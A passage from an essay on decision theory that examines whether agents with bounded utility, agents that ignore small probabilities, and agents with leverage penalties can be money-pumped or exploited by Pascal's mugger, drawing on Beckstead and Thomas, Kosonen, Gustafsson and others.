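The threshold falls as the world gets better because the value of a single life shrinks faster than the value of a miracle. With 9*K* lives in the background, the agent has only a tenth as much to gain from a miracle, but a single life is worth only a hundredth as much to it, so it gives one up more readily.

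The limit must also be low enough. With *K* at 10¹⁰, the agent would not give up a life for Pascal's chance of 1 in 10¹⁶. With *K* at 10²⁰, the threshold would be 10⁻²⁰, and the agent would give up a life for the same chance if the promise were large enough. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a limit of practical size looks like indifference to large numbers, while a limit far beyond that is practically the same as none. The author replies that the limit is above what he hopes for humanity even if things go very well, though not wildly above it. A limit that high stops only the muggers whom the agent already considers extremely improbable.

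### Distant planets and ancient Egypt

Since the threshold depends on *W*, the agent's choices depend on lives it cannot affect. This conflicts with what Kosonen calls Simple Separability, the principle that uncertainty about what happens in distant places should not influence a choice that makes no difference there, at least when the prospects have finitely many outcomes.

In Kosonen's example, an agent on Earth must choose between two prospects, More and Less, while the inhabitants of Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light-years away, face a prospect of their own. The numbers here fit the function above, and *N* can be arbitrarily large.

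| | State 1 (10%) | State 2 (0.1%) | State 3 (89.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | *N* lives | 0 | 0 |
| Less | 0 | 10¹³ lives | 0 |
| Kepler-186f | 10¹³ lives | 0 | 0 |

If there were nobody on Kepler-186f, the agent would choose More, which offers more lives at a hundred times the probability, but with the planet included, it chooses Less. In state 1 the universe already contains 1,000 times *K* lives, so even an unlimited number of extra lives would add only about 0.001 to the agent's utility. At a probability of 10 percent, More is therefore worth at most about 0.0001. Less adds almost 1 at a probability of 0.1 percent, so it is worth about 0.001, ten times as much.

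Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any agent with an upper limit on utility will, in some cases, fail to prefer a trillion times more lives at a trillion times the probability.

The background can also make the agent accept a long shot that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose Safe adds one life for certain, and Risky has a 19 percent chance of adding ten. Whenever Risky would succeed, Kepler-186f has no lives. Otherwise it has from one to nine, and each of those numbers has an overall probability of 9 percent. If the agent chooses Safe, the total is 1 with probability 19 percent and each number from 2 to 10 with probability 9 percent. If it chooses Risky, the total is each number from 1 to 9 with probability 9 percent and 10 with probability 19 percent. Choosing Risky instead of Safe moves ten percentage points of probability from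 a total of 1 to a total of 10, so Stochastic Dominance favours Risky, and so does any agent for whom more lives are always better.

By the same construction, if the background has a trillion possible totals instead of ten, the agent must give up one sure life for roughly a 1 in 10¹² chance of a trillion. It would refuse this trade in an otherwise empty universe, because the chance is far below its threshold of 10⁻¹⁰. Kosonen uses this construction to show that Stochastic Dominance and Simple Separability together imply fanaticism. An agent with bounded utility keeps Stochastic Dominance and gives up Simple Separability.

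Wilkinson's Egyptology objection applies the same point to the past. Suppose someone offers the agent a 3 in 10¹¹ chance of unlimited good in exchange for one life. It should refuse if hardly any good lives came before and accept if there were 90 billion, so it may need to consult historians before answering. Egypt alone would rarely settle the matter, since adding a billion good lives to 90 billion would lower the threshold for accepting by only about 1 percent. The total for the whole universe matters much more, and the agent has little hope of learning it. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* thinks the objection matters less in practice, because an agent that adds value bit by bit can see its returns diminishing.

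Defenders of the bound have a better reply in Kosonen's essay, which shows that no one who accepts Stochastic Dominance can accept Separability for all prospects. Suppose two St Petersburg games, one on Earth and one on Kepler-186f, depend on the same dime. If the dime first lands heads on flip *n*, each planet gets 2ⁿ lives. Now suppose a penny flip decides which planet gets only one life, while the other gets twice the usual prize minus one. Each planet's own game is now worse, because it pays 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities as it used to pay 2, 4, 8 and so on. By Separability, replacing both games should therefore make things worse overall. But the two planets together receive as many lives as before, however the coins land.

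This reply leaves the dispute open. The two planets' results depend on the same coins, and a version of Separability restricted to independent prospects is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. Kosonen reports that this restricted version and Stochastic Dominance together still imply fanaticism. A supporter of fanaticism then has to explain why Separability should hold only for independent prospects.

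### Can an adversary exploit the background?

If beliefs about remote lives change how much the agent will give up for a gamble, an adversary might profit by changing those beliefs. For example, a ticket might give a 3 in 10⁹ chance of an unlimited number of lives. The agent values it at about 300 lives if it believes there are 90 billion good lives elsewhere (*W* = 9*K*), and at about 30 if it believes there are none. The adversary convinces the agent that the 90 billion lives exist and sells it the ticket for 290 lives, then convinces it that they don't and buys the ticket back for 40. The agent has lost 250 lives, and the adversary can repeat the trades.

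By Gustafsson's standard this isn't a money pump, because the agent did not know the whole set-up in advance. If it had known, it would have expected the second story when it heard the first, and would have trusted neither. An agent that updates in the standard way cannot expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction on average. It also never expects to do worse by learning honest information for free, whereas Lin pays to avoid learning her result. A liar can also cheat agents with unbounded utility, for instance by convincing a buyer that a painting is a Rembrandt and later that it is a fake.

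The bound does give liars more ways to influence what an agent will pay. An agent that values lives linearly would pay the same for a chance of a million lives however many people live elsewhere. The amount a bounded agent would pay depends on claims about remote galaxies and lost civilizations, which are easy to make and hard to check.

### Bounding each choice separately

To keep the background from affecting the agent's choices, a designer might bound the difference that each choice makes instead of the value of the whole world. Every choice would then start from zero, and the threshold would stay at about 1/*K* whatever happened in Egypt. But an agent that follows this rule can be exploited.

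Suppose an agent values a gain or loss of *x* dollars at tanh(*x*/500), an S-shaped function that equals 0 at zero and always stays between −1 and 1. It faces two unrelated choices and considers each on its own:

- **A gain:** $240 for certain has a utility of 0.446. A 25 percent chance of $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.241, so the agent takes the $240.
- **A loss:** Losing $750 for certain has a utility of −0.905. A 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 has an expected utility of −0.723, so the agent takes the gamble.

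| | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The two options it chose | +$240 | −$760 |
| The two options it rejected | +$250 | −$750 |

The rejected pair has the same odds as the chosen pair and is $10 better in every case. An agent that applied the same function to its total would prefer the rejected pair to the chosen one, though its first choice would be to take both gambles.

An exploiter could get far more than $10 by changing the sure amounts. This agent would accept $123 instead of the chance to win $1,000, and would rather risk losing $1,000 than lose $458 for certain. Those choices leave it $419 worse off than the opposite choices would.

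Economists call this habit of deciding each choice on its own "narrow bracketing." The example with $240 and $750 uses the proportions of an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) turned that experiment into a general result in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*. They define a gamble's risk premium as its expected value minus the sure sum that the agent considers equally good. The premium is about $127 for the chance of winning $1,000 above. Subtracting $1,000 from both outcomes of that gamble gives the gamble on losing $1,000, whose premium is about −$293, a change of about $420. If shifting a gamble in this way changes its premium, then for any sum smaller than the change, some pair of independent choices costs a narrow bracketer that sum.

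Only linear and exponential utility functions have risk premiums that never change, and neither is bounded both above and below. So any agent that bounds gains and losses separately for each choice is vulnerable to such a pair. Rabin and Weizsäcker also show that even a slight tendency to bracket narrowly is enough to make an agent vulnerable. They connect their result to de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem, which implies that a narrow bracketer who isn't risk-neutral will choose badly among some set of correlated gambles.

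People make this mistake too. In the laboratory, 28 percent of participants chose the worse pair when they played for up to £10, and about 60 percent did so when the stakes were imaginary and a hundred times larger. When the researchers instead showed the totals for the four possible combinations, nobody in the laboratory chose the worse one, and only 6 percent did in a survey of the US population.

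An exponential function such as 1 − *e*^(−*x*/*K*) comes closest to avoiding both the dependence on the background and the loss from narrow bracketing. Its threshold stays at about 1/*K* however many lives already exist, and an agent that uses it can consider independent gambles one at a time without losing by it. But the function has no lower limit and falls very steeply for large losses. With *K* at 10¹⁰, the agent would give up a life to avert a 1 in 10⁵³ chance of a harm as bad as losing a trillion lives, so a mugger could exploit it by making threats instead of promises.

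### The case against timidity

Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if, in some cases, no increase in a payoff can make up for even a slight drop in its probability. An expected-utility maximizer is timid exactly when its utility has an upper limit. They call the opposite view reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, and find both timidity and recklessness hard to accept.

The devil who offers longer lives at slightly worse odds illustrates timidity. An agent with utility *x*/(*K* + *x*), where *x* is now in years of life and *K* is 10¹⁰ years, stops after 13 trades, with a 98.7 percent chance of living ten trillion years. Although stopping there seems sensible, it means refusing a fourteenth trade that would make the agent's life ten times as long and reduce its chances by a tenth of a percent.

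Beckstead and Thomas use a case in which the prize was unlikely to begin with to answer a defender who might say that even a slight risk to such a huge prize is serious. A mechanism has a 10 percent chance of being triggered, which would save 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify it so that it would save 10,000 lives if triggered, except for a 1 percent chance that it fails and saves only 999. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. The agent with *K* at 10¹⁰ lives accepts 19 modifications and refuses the twentieth. It gives up a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10²³ lives instead of 10²² to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of saving one fewer life.

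Bounded utility can also imply extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose the utility of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is very close to the upper limit. The agent may then prefer a coin flip between 10¹⁰ happy years and an hour of misery to a coin flip between 10⁸⁰ happy years and an hour and one second of misery. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. An agent close to its lower limit would turn down a great reduction in suffering if accepting it made the suffering slightly more likely.

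Bounding utility doesn't even stop improbable hypotheses from governing an agent's choices. In one of their cases, historians in a utopia are almost sure that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out that an earlier generation hid its horrors. Suppose there have been 999*K* good lives so far if the accepted history is true, and almost none if it is false. One more good life then adds a million times as much utility if the history is false as it does if the history is true. An agent that thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the history is false would value an act that helps one person only if it is false as much as an act that helps about 1,000 people only if it is true.

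An agent whose utility rises less with the next trillion lives need not think those lives less valuable, although these objections assume it must. A bounded function can still rank every larger number of good lives above every smaller one, and it can flatten because of the agent's attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas accept that expected utility theory allows this, but think the caution a bounded function requires is too extreme to be plausible.

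*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends the view that values themselves are bounded. When its author imagines improving a utopia, each change seems to matter less than the one before, whereas an agent that wanted only paperclips could always add more and gain as much each time. A commenter replies that an agent with bounded utility would become jaded, caring less about each new thing as it approached its limit. Neither impression is strong evidence, because nobody has experienced such quantities.

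The best argument for bounding utility is that it avoids the problems of reckless theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, even one that doesn't maximize expected utility, must violate some very plausible dominance principle, as Lin does. Reckless agents are also likely to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine such agents at the end of technological progress, neglecting a utopia they could build and spending nearly everything on research into infinite payoffs that they are almost sure is futile. Occasionally refusing a trillionfold improvement may be a smaller fault than this, though that is a judgement, not something a money pump can show.

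Uncertainty about values makes it hard to keep utility bounded. Suppose an agent is unsure which theory of value is right, that the agent and each theory maximize expected utility, and that the agent never goes against a preference all the theories share. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum, even if that theory's weight is one in a million. The agent could cap the sum, but it would then sometimes go against a preference all the theories share. Beckstead and Thomas mention the alternative of acting only on the theory one finds most credible, which keeps utility bounded if that theory's function is bounded.

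## Can an agent that ignores small probabilities be money-pumped?

If an agent treats probabilities below a threshold as zero, an exploiter can lead it into a sure loss, even when the agent looks ahead. The exploiter needs only two modest prizes and one random event, whereas Lin's exploiter needs a game with no upper limit on its prizes. This works because a chance that is large enough to count after the event may be too small to count before it, so the agent changes its mind about which prize it wants. An agent with a single bounded utility function never changes its mind this way, because it weighs every outcome by its full probability.

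### Dropping improbable outcomes

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities in a letter of 1714, long before Pascal's mugging was devised, and the philosopher Bradley Monton calls the idea "Nicolausian discounting" after him. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues for it on the grounds that in situations like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging, people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. Hájek and Jackson add in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the problem doesn't require a mugger. Any stranger in a crowd might, with some tiny probability, repay the gift of a wallet with a vast reward, so a maximizer could have reason to approach strangers and give them its money.

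The simplest version of discounting considers each outcome separately. With a threshold of 1 percent, the agent ignores every outcome less likely than that, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then maximizes expected utility.

The philosopher Nicholas J.J. Smith proposed a more flexible version in 2014, which he calls "rationally negligible probabilities". As Hájek and Jackson quote it, the principle holds that for any lottery in any decision problem there is some positive probability ε such that the agent "need not consider" outcomes less likely than ε. The agent may ignore such outcomes but doesn't have to, and ε may differ from one lottery to the next. Smith defends the principle on grounds of tolerance, arguing that no practical standard can demand infinite precision, so a decision must count as fully rational if it is accurate to within some margin.

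Read literally, Smith's principle is very weak when a lottery has finitely many outcomes, because an agent can satisfy it by choosing an ε smaller than all their probabilities. The principle has more effect in the St Petersburg game, where it lets the agent ignore all but finitely many of the prizes. To refuse the mugger, an agent also has to choose an ε above 1 in 10¹⁶, which the principle doesn't require.

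### How the description changes the choice

The simplest version has a serious flaw, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability ½. If "ten happy years" counts as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold and the agent should accept. But those years could go in so many slightly different ways that each has a probability below the threshold. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the agent ignores them all and doesn't care whether it gets the ten years.

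Sometimes every outcome falls below the threshold. For example, if the agent will live for a random length of time between zero and one year, each exact length has probability zero. The agent can't ignore all of them, because then it would have nothing left to compare.

A natural fix is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome, but this makes tiny differences in value matter a great deal. Suppose an agent values money linearly and a ball is drawn from an urn of 200 numbered balls. A plain ticket pays $100 if the ball is numbered from 1 to 100, and nothing otherwise. A bonus ticket pays the same plus one cent for ball 1, two cents for ball 2, and so on up to a dollar for ball 100. The agent values the plain ticket at $50. But the bonus ticket has a hundred different winning amounts, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, so the agent ignores them all and values the ticket at $0.

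An exploiter can therefore charge the agent $20 to exchange a bonus ticket for a plain one. This single trade leaves the agent at least $20 worse off whichever ball comes out, even though the agent knows all the terms.

Monton's view has a partial remedy, which is to break ties by dominance. Between two options the agent values equally, it picks the one that turns out at least as well in every case and better in some. But the two tickets aren't tied, so the agent would have to check for dominance before it ignored any small probabilities. Even this check wouldn't protect the agent if the bonus ticket paid only $70 for ball 1. The bonus ticket would then no longer dominate the plain ticket minus $20, and the agent would make a trade that left it worse off for 199 of the 200 balls. Beckstead and Thomas make the general objection that dominance reasoning doesn't help when one option almost dominates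 another.

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories ignoring improbable states of the world cannot avoid this dependence on description. Barrington adds that an agent following such a theory becomes insensitive to differences among the states it ignores. With a 1 percent threshold, it is indifferent between a 0.5 percent and a 0.005 percent risk of death, and it would accept the larger risk for a cent.

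### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting, though they ultimately reject it. The agent considers how likely it is to do at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome, rather than how likely that exact outcome is. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the worst 1 percent and the best 1 percent of the probability, and takes the expected value of what remains. It uses the two tails only to break ties.

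Describing the outcomes more finely no longer matters, because outcomes of nearly equal value are next to each other in the line. For the bonus ticket, the agent cuts off the two highest prizes and 1 percent of the chance of winning nothing. The rest is worth about $50.25, slightly more than the plain ticket, as it should be. The agent also refuses Bostrom's mugger, because the promised days fall entirely within the best 1 percent.

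Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting is an extreme form of risk-weighted expected utility theory. In that theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, an agent may give bad or good outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Tail discounting therefore has some of the theory's virtues, including respect for dominance. But it violates Independence, and that is enough to make an agent who follows it vulnerable to a money pump.

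### Two prizes and one event

Suppose again that the threshold is 1 percent, and that the agent values the prizes in proportion to their size. X is a 2 percent chance of 1,000 units, and Y is 10 units for certain. The agent prefers X, which has twice the expected value.

Now suppose that each prize is available only if an event with a 25 percent probability occurs. If it does, an X contract gives the agent X, and a Y contract gives it Y. Otherwise, neither contract gives it anything.

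| | Full expected value | Value if the agent ignores chances below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| X: 2% chance of 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Y: 10 for certain | 10 | 10 |
| X contract: 0.5% chance of 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Y contract: 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Before the event, the agent prefers the Y contract, because the X contract's chance of paying 1,000 is now so small that the agent ignores it. If the event occurs, that chance rises to 2 percent and the agent prefers X again.

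An exploiter can charge an agent that holds an X contract twice. The agent first pays 1 to exchange it for a Y contract, which is still worth 1.5 after the fee. If the event occurs, the agent pays another 1 to change Y back into X, since X is worth 19 after the fee and Y is worth only 10. The agent then has X, as it would have without trading, but has lost 2. If the event doesn't occur, the agent gets nothing from either contract and has lost 1.

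This version works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. A sophisticated agent would keep its X contract, because it would foresee that it would later change Y back into X and that the first payment would be wasted.

### Paying to remove an offer

To exploit a sophisticated agent that holds a Y contract, the exploiter tells it his whole plan. If the agent pays him 1 unit now, he will go away. If it refuses and the event occurs, he will offer to exchange Y for X at no charge.

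The agent reasons backwards. If the event occurs, it will accept the exchange, because it prefers X to Y. Refusing to pay now therefore amounts to holding an X contract, which it values at zero. Paying the fee of 1 lets it keep the Y contract, which it values at 2.5, so it pays.

The agent could have kept the Y contract for free by refusing to pay and then declining the exchange. Because it paid the fee, it is 1 unit worse off whether or not the event occurs. It knew everything the exploiter knew, so this is a money pump by the strict standard. Like Lin's exploiter, this exploiter never has to deliver what he offers.

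The discounting agent violates Independence when it goes from comparing the prizes to comparing the contracts. Each contract combines a 25 percent chance of the original prize with a 75 percent chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximizer multiplies both values by a quarter, from 20 to 5 and from 10 to 2.5, so its preference stays the same. The discounting agent multiplies the value of Y by a quarter but the value of X by zero.

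The agent can lose almost as much as it hopes to gain. Suppose X is a 1.01 percent chance of 2,000 and the event has a probability of 98 percent. The chance of winning 2,000 through the X contract is then just under 1 percent, so the agent ignores it. The Y contract is worth 9.8, and the agent would pay 9 to protect that contract from an offer the agent could decline.

Lowering the threshold doesn't protect an agent with unbounded utility. If it ignores only chances below one in a billion, the exploiter makes X a two-in-a-billion chance of 10 billion units, keeps Y at 10, and uses the same 25 percent event. Tail discounting doesn't protect the agent either, though the exploiter should raise the prize, because the agent cuts off half of the 2 percent chance and values X at about 10.2 when the prize is 1,000, barely more than Y. With a prize of 2,000, the agent values X at about 20.4, the X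 contract at nothing, and the Y contract at about 2.4, so it again pays 1 to keep the Y contract.

Smith's principle lets the agent avoid this problem, because ε can differ between lotteries. The agent could use a threshold of 0.25 percent before the event and 1 percent after it. It would then count the 0.5 percent chance and prefer the X contract from the start. But an agent that lowers its threshold whenever a chance depends on an earlier event is no longer protected against the mugger. He could divide his promise into two parts: a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance that he has magical powers, and a 1 percent chance that he keeps his word if he does. If he turned out to have powers, the remaining 1 percent chance would not be below the threshold. To be consistent, the agent would have to lower its threshold beforehand to 1 in 10¹⁶, the chance that both parts are true, and it would then count the promise.

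### Gustafsson's pump for Independence

The scheme with the Y contract has the same structure as the earlier one with the die and the lottery ticket. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this structure against any agent that prefers A to B but prefers a mixture of B and C to a mixture of A and C at the same odds. The argument assumes that an agent will always pay some price, however small, to get what it strictly prefers, but it doesn't assume that the agent already obeys the other axioms of expected utility theory.

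Many money pumps require an agent with foresight to predict what it would do after making a mistake, when it may have no reason to trust its own rationality. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty by putting the fee at the beginning. Once the agent pays, it has no further choices to make, so the argument assumes only that the agent chooses rationally, and expects to do so, as long as it has not yet made an irrational choice.

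Another objection is that the agent can't keep the Y contract for free, since it can't now make itself decline X later. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational for an agent with these preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't count on itself to decline X.

A defender might also describe the outcomes more finely, saying that the agent refuses to pay because it dislikes "Y minus 1, when I could have had Y" more than plain "Y minus 1". Gustafsson replies that without limits on such descriptions, any series of choices would count as consistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and argues that whether a payment was avoidable is not a rational basis for such a preference. The remaining way to avoid the pump is to be resolute and refuse both the fee and the exchange.

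### When the agent already holds a ticket

Gustafsson has another pump for preferences that violate Independence in a less obvious way. The best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89 percent of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Since that part is the same whichever option one takes, it shouldn't affect the preference.

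An agent that ignores small probabilities can make the same kind of switch. Suppose someone draws one of 1,000 balls, numbered 1 to 1,000. Contract X pays 1,000 units for balls 1 to 5, and contract Y pays 10 units for balls 1 to 250. The agent may also hold a side ticket that pays 1,000 units for balls 995 to 1,000, whichever contract it chooses.

| | Without the side ticket | With the side ticket |
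|---|---|---|
| X contract | 0.5% chance of 1,000, which the agent ignores: 0 | 1.1% chance of 1,000: 11 |
| Y contract | 25% chance of 10: 2.5 | The same, with a 0.6% chance of 1,000 that the agent ignores: about 2.5 |

The agent prefers the Y contract when it doesn't have the side ticket, but switches to the X contract when it does, because the two small chances of 1,000 then together exceed the threshold.

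An exploiter can take advantage of this when a coin toss decides what the agent gets. Heads gives it the X contract alone, and tails gives it the Y contract with the side ticket. Before the toss, the exploiter asks for 1 unit to leave. If the agent refuses, he will offer to swap its contract for the other one after the toss, for 2 units. The agent would accept after either result, since it values swapping at 0.5 and not swapping at 0 after heads, and at 9 and about 2.5 after tails. Before the toss, however, a plan to swap after either result gives the agent the same prizes at the same odds as never swapping, minus 2. So it pays 1 to avoid losing 2, although it could have declined every offer.

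This agent's choices depend on something they don't affect, like those of the bounded agent that consults historians about Egypt. The bounded agent doesn't suffer a sure loss from that dependence, because it weighs its total outcomes the same way before and after the toss.

### The price of reaching the threshold

The simplest version of discounting also violates Continuity, the axiom that rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. Suppose the agent ignores chances below 1 percent but counts a chance of exactly 1 percent. It values a 1 percent chance of 1,000 at 10 and prefers it to a sure 5. Mixing this gamble with any further chance of getting nothing, however small, lowers the chance of winning below 1 percent, so the agent values the mixture at zero and prefers the 5.

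An agent with a chance slightly below 1 percent would therefore pay 9 units to raise it to 1 percent. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes this borderline case, in which an exploiter collects a fixed sum while giving up almost nothing.

This argument is only almost a money pump, because the agent's 9 units buy a tiny increase in its chance of getting 1,000. A strict money pump could not establish Continuity on its own, because some agents violate Continuity but satisfy the other axioms and cannot be led into a sure loss. Gustafsson mentions one such agent, which considers the chance of the worst outcome first and uses better outcomes only to break ties. Criticizing this agent requires the additional principle that one should not pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance. This limitation matters less for the discounting agent, because it also violates Independence.

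Tail discounting avoids this particular jump. Once the chance of getting 1,000 exceeds 1 percent, the agent counts only the part above 1 percent, so the value it assigns to that chance rises smoothly from zero.

### Small risks that add up

In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson (2020) object to ignoring risks that are small enough, on grounds other than money pumps. They argue that it leads people either to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of someone, or to depend on information that ordinary people don't have. Suppose a factory's emissions are sure to kill exactly one person out of a billion, each with the same chance of being the victim. An official who considers each person's risk separately ignores them all. He can avoid this by considering the probability that someone will die, but then he needs to know about all the risks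 together, and he usually knows only a few of them.

Smith's principle can handle the first half of this problem. It permits the official to ignore small risks but doesn't require him to, so he can treat "someone dies" as one outcome with a probability of 1. The principle is less helpful for the second half because it doesn't specify which risks belong together.

Yoaav Isaacs made a related objection in *Probabilities cannot be rationally neglected* (2016), arguing that Smith's agent may take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards unless it violates dominance. Smith replied that the case depends on an infinite decision, which may not be legitimate, and that the result would not be so bad anyway. His doubt about infinite decisions resembles the reply to McGee's endless list of bets. It is awkward for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities because of the St Petersburg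 game, which is also infinite. It also doesn't apply to the pump with X and Y, in which everything is finite.

### Cibinel's dilemma

The most general objection concerns lotteries in which every outcome is improbable, such as a draw from a very large urn. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues that the agent needs a procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore, and that any such procedure will lead it either to make choices as fanatical as those the procedure was meant to prevent or to have cyclic preferences.

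Tail discounting can lead to fanatical choices. Suppose the agent already has exactly a 1 percent chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, which makes up the full 1 percent that it cuts off. A mugger offers to raise the chance by 1 in 10¹⁶ in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The agent counts this additional chance in full and values it at about 102 days, so it hands over the wallet, as Pascal did with the same figures.

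To avoid this, a designer might have the agent consider only the differences between two options. For each pair, it would add up the probabilities of all cases with the same difference, and ignore any difference whose total probability is below 1 percent. This also solves the problem with the bonus ticket, since the agent would see that the exchange costs it $20 in half of all cases and gains it nothing.

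But this agent has cyclic preferences. Suppose someone again draws one of 200 balls and offers the agent a series of trades. Each trade gives it one cent whatever happens and costs it $1,000 if a particular ball comes out, a different ball each time. The agent accepts each trade because it ignores the 0.5 percent chance of losing $1,000. After 200 trades, it has gained $2 and lost $1,000 whichever ball comes out, so it prefers its starting position to its final one, even though it preferred each new position to the one before. An exploiter can pump such preferences in the same way as the professor's, even if the agent looks ahead.

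Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid the dilemma. He concludes that without a general framework for discounting, one must either accept the problems of fanaticism or question whether a normative theory of decision is possible. The second conclusion seems too strong. Bounded utility avoids both halves of the dilemma, although it brings back the dependence on distant planets.

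### Ignoring only what is far-fetched

Defenders of discounting have a better reply if they don't rely on probability alone. Hájek and Jackson list Monton among several philosophers who hold that one may ignore only outlandish or far-fetched possibilities. An agent following this rule could ignore the possibility that a mugger has magical powers, but would still consider every ball in a large urn, because drawing any particular ball is improbable but ordinary.

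Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) develops a formal theory of this sort in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. He replaces the probability threshold with what he calls normic risk, which depends on how abnormal an event would be, not how probable it is. Kosonen describes another variant, in which the agent first assumes that everything it knows is true and then maximizes expected utility. Such an agent ignores the mugger if it knows that he is lying.

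It is hard to say which possibilities are far-fetched. In a case that Hájek and Jackson take from another author, a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and asks for a wallet in return for releasing it if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, yet handing over the wallet seems more reasonable than paying the mugger. Hájek and Jackson consider identifying far-fetched possibilities notoriously difficult and think most attempts lead to paradoxes of their own.

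Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* instead argues that evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this sometimes justifies rounding it down to zero. This applies to the mugger, because nobody can measure the chance that the mugger has magical powers. It gives no reason to ignore a 0.5 percent chance in a lottery with known odds, so an agent that followed the argument strictly would avoid the pump with X and Y described above.

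These proposals can avoid the pump because the agent may ignore the same possibilities before and after the 25 percent event. If it considers the 1,000 units far-fetched, it ignores them at both times and always prefers Y; otherwise, it counts them at both times and always prefers X. An agent that never changes what it ignores is in effect an expected-utility maximizer that assigns probability zero to some possibilities, so it satisfies Independence.

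The drawback is that no evidence could ever make the agent take those possibilities seriously. If the mugger made the stars spell his name, a reasonable agent would stop ignoring his promises. But if the agent had given such a display some chance beforehand, while ignoring what the mugger could do after it, its preferences may change when the display occurs, as they did when the 25 percent event occurred. In that case, an exploiter could charge the agent in advance to remove an offer that it would accept only after seeing the display.

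## Can an agent that penalizes claims of large influence be exploited?

An agent with a leverage penalty guards against fanaticism through its prior, so it gives small probabilities their full weight and puts no limit on utility. If it also has a complexity penalty and changes its beliefs only by Bayesian updating, the standard Dutch books and money pumps don't work on it. But when it sees something it had considered almost impossible, it can either keep disbelieving Pascal's mugger or decide that its prior was wrong. An agent that plans to revise its prior in such cases can be led into a sure loss.

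### Why great influence should be rare

The economist Robin Hanson made the original suggestion in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers had proposed a low prior for worlds in which many people get hurt. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such harm has little to do with what a random person claims they can cause.

*Pascal's Muggle* makes this a counting argument. Suppose a person is "solely responsible" for an event only if it depended on the decisions of at most ten people, and suppose at most ten such events can settle anyone's fate. Then at most 100 people can be solely responsible for the fates of the same *N* people. An agent picked at random from everyone who exists therefore has at most a 100 in *N* chance of being one of them. If a mugger promises to save *N* lives, the expected number saved is at most *N* × 100/*N*, or 100, so he can't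 raise it above 100 by promising to save more people.

This count doesn't seem to cover Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal more days of Pascal's own life. But Yudkowsky gives another version that counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. At most 100 in *N* points can have this kind of influence over *N* others, and each of Pascal's future days could count as a point. The argument holds only for finite networks.

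A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* described a mugger whose offer avoids the penalty. The mugger claims to run simulations of human civilization one after another and to make an offer to a few people in each. For $5, he will keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). If his story is true, perhaps one person in a billion receives such an offer, so affecting a googolplex of others isn't rare. Hanson's count doesn't apply, since nobody's fate depends on one speck of dust. An agent that adds up tiny benefits without limit would still have reason to pay.

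### The penny bargain

A leverage penalty isn't enough to protect an agent even from the ordinary mugger. Suppose he asks for $5 to save *N* lives, and the agent gives his promise a probability of exactly 1/*N*. Paying then saves one life in expectation, which is cheap at $5. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the agent bargains for a better price, offering a penny for *N*/500 lives. A promise 500 times smaller is 500 times as probable, so the penny also buys one expected life. The mugger accepts, and the agent pays him, believing it has a good deal.

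The size of the promise no longer matters, but any stranger who makes one can still collect money. A complexity penalty stops this. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to describe, its probability falls by a further factor of about 10³⁰. The expected benefit then falls from one life to 10⁻³⁰ of a life, so the agent wouldn't pay even a penny.

The second penalty is also needed to keep the sum of expected utilities finite. With the leverage penalty alone, the agent might give a probability of 1/*N* to saving *N* lives, 1/(*N* + 1) to saving *N* + 1 lives, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. The probabilities would also add up to more than 1. A complexity prior alone fails too, because the stakes can grow faster than the penalty, as in the St Petersburg program.

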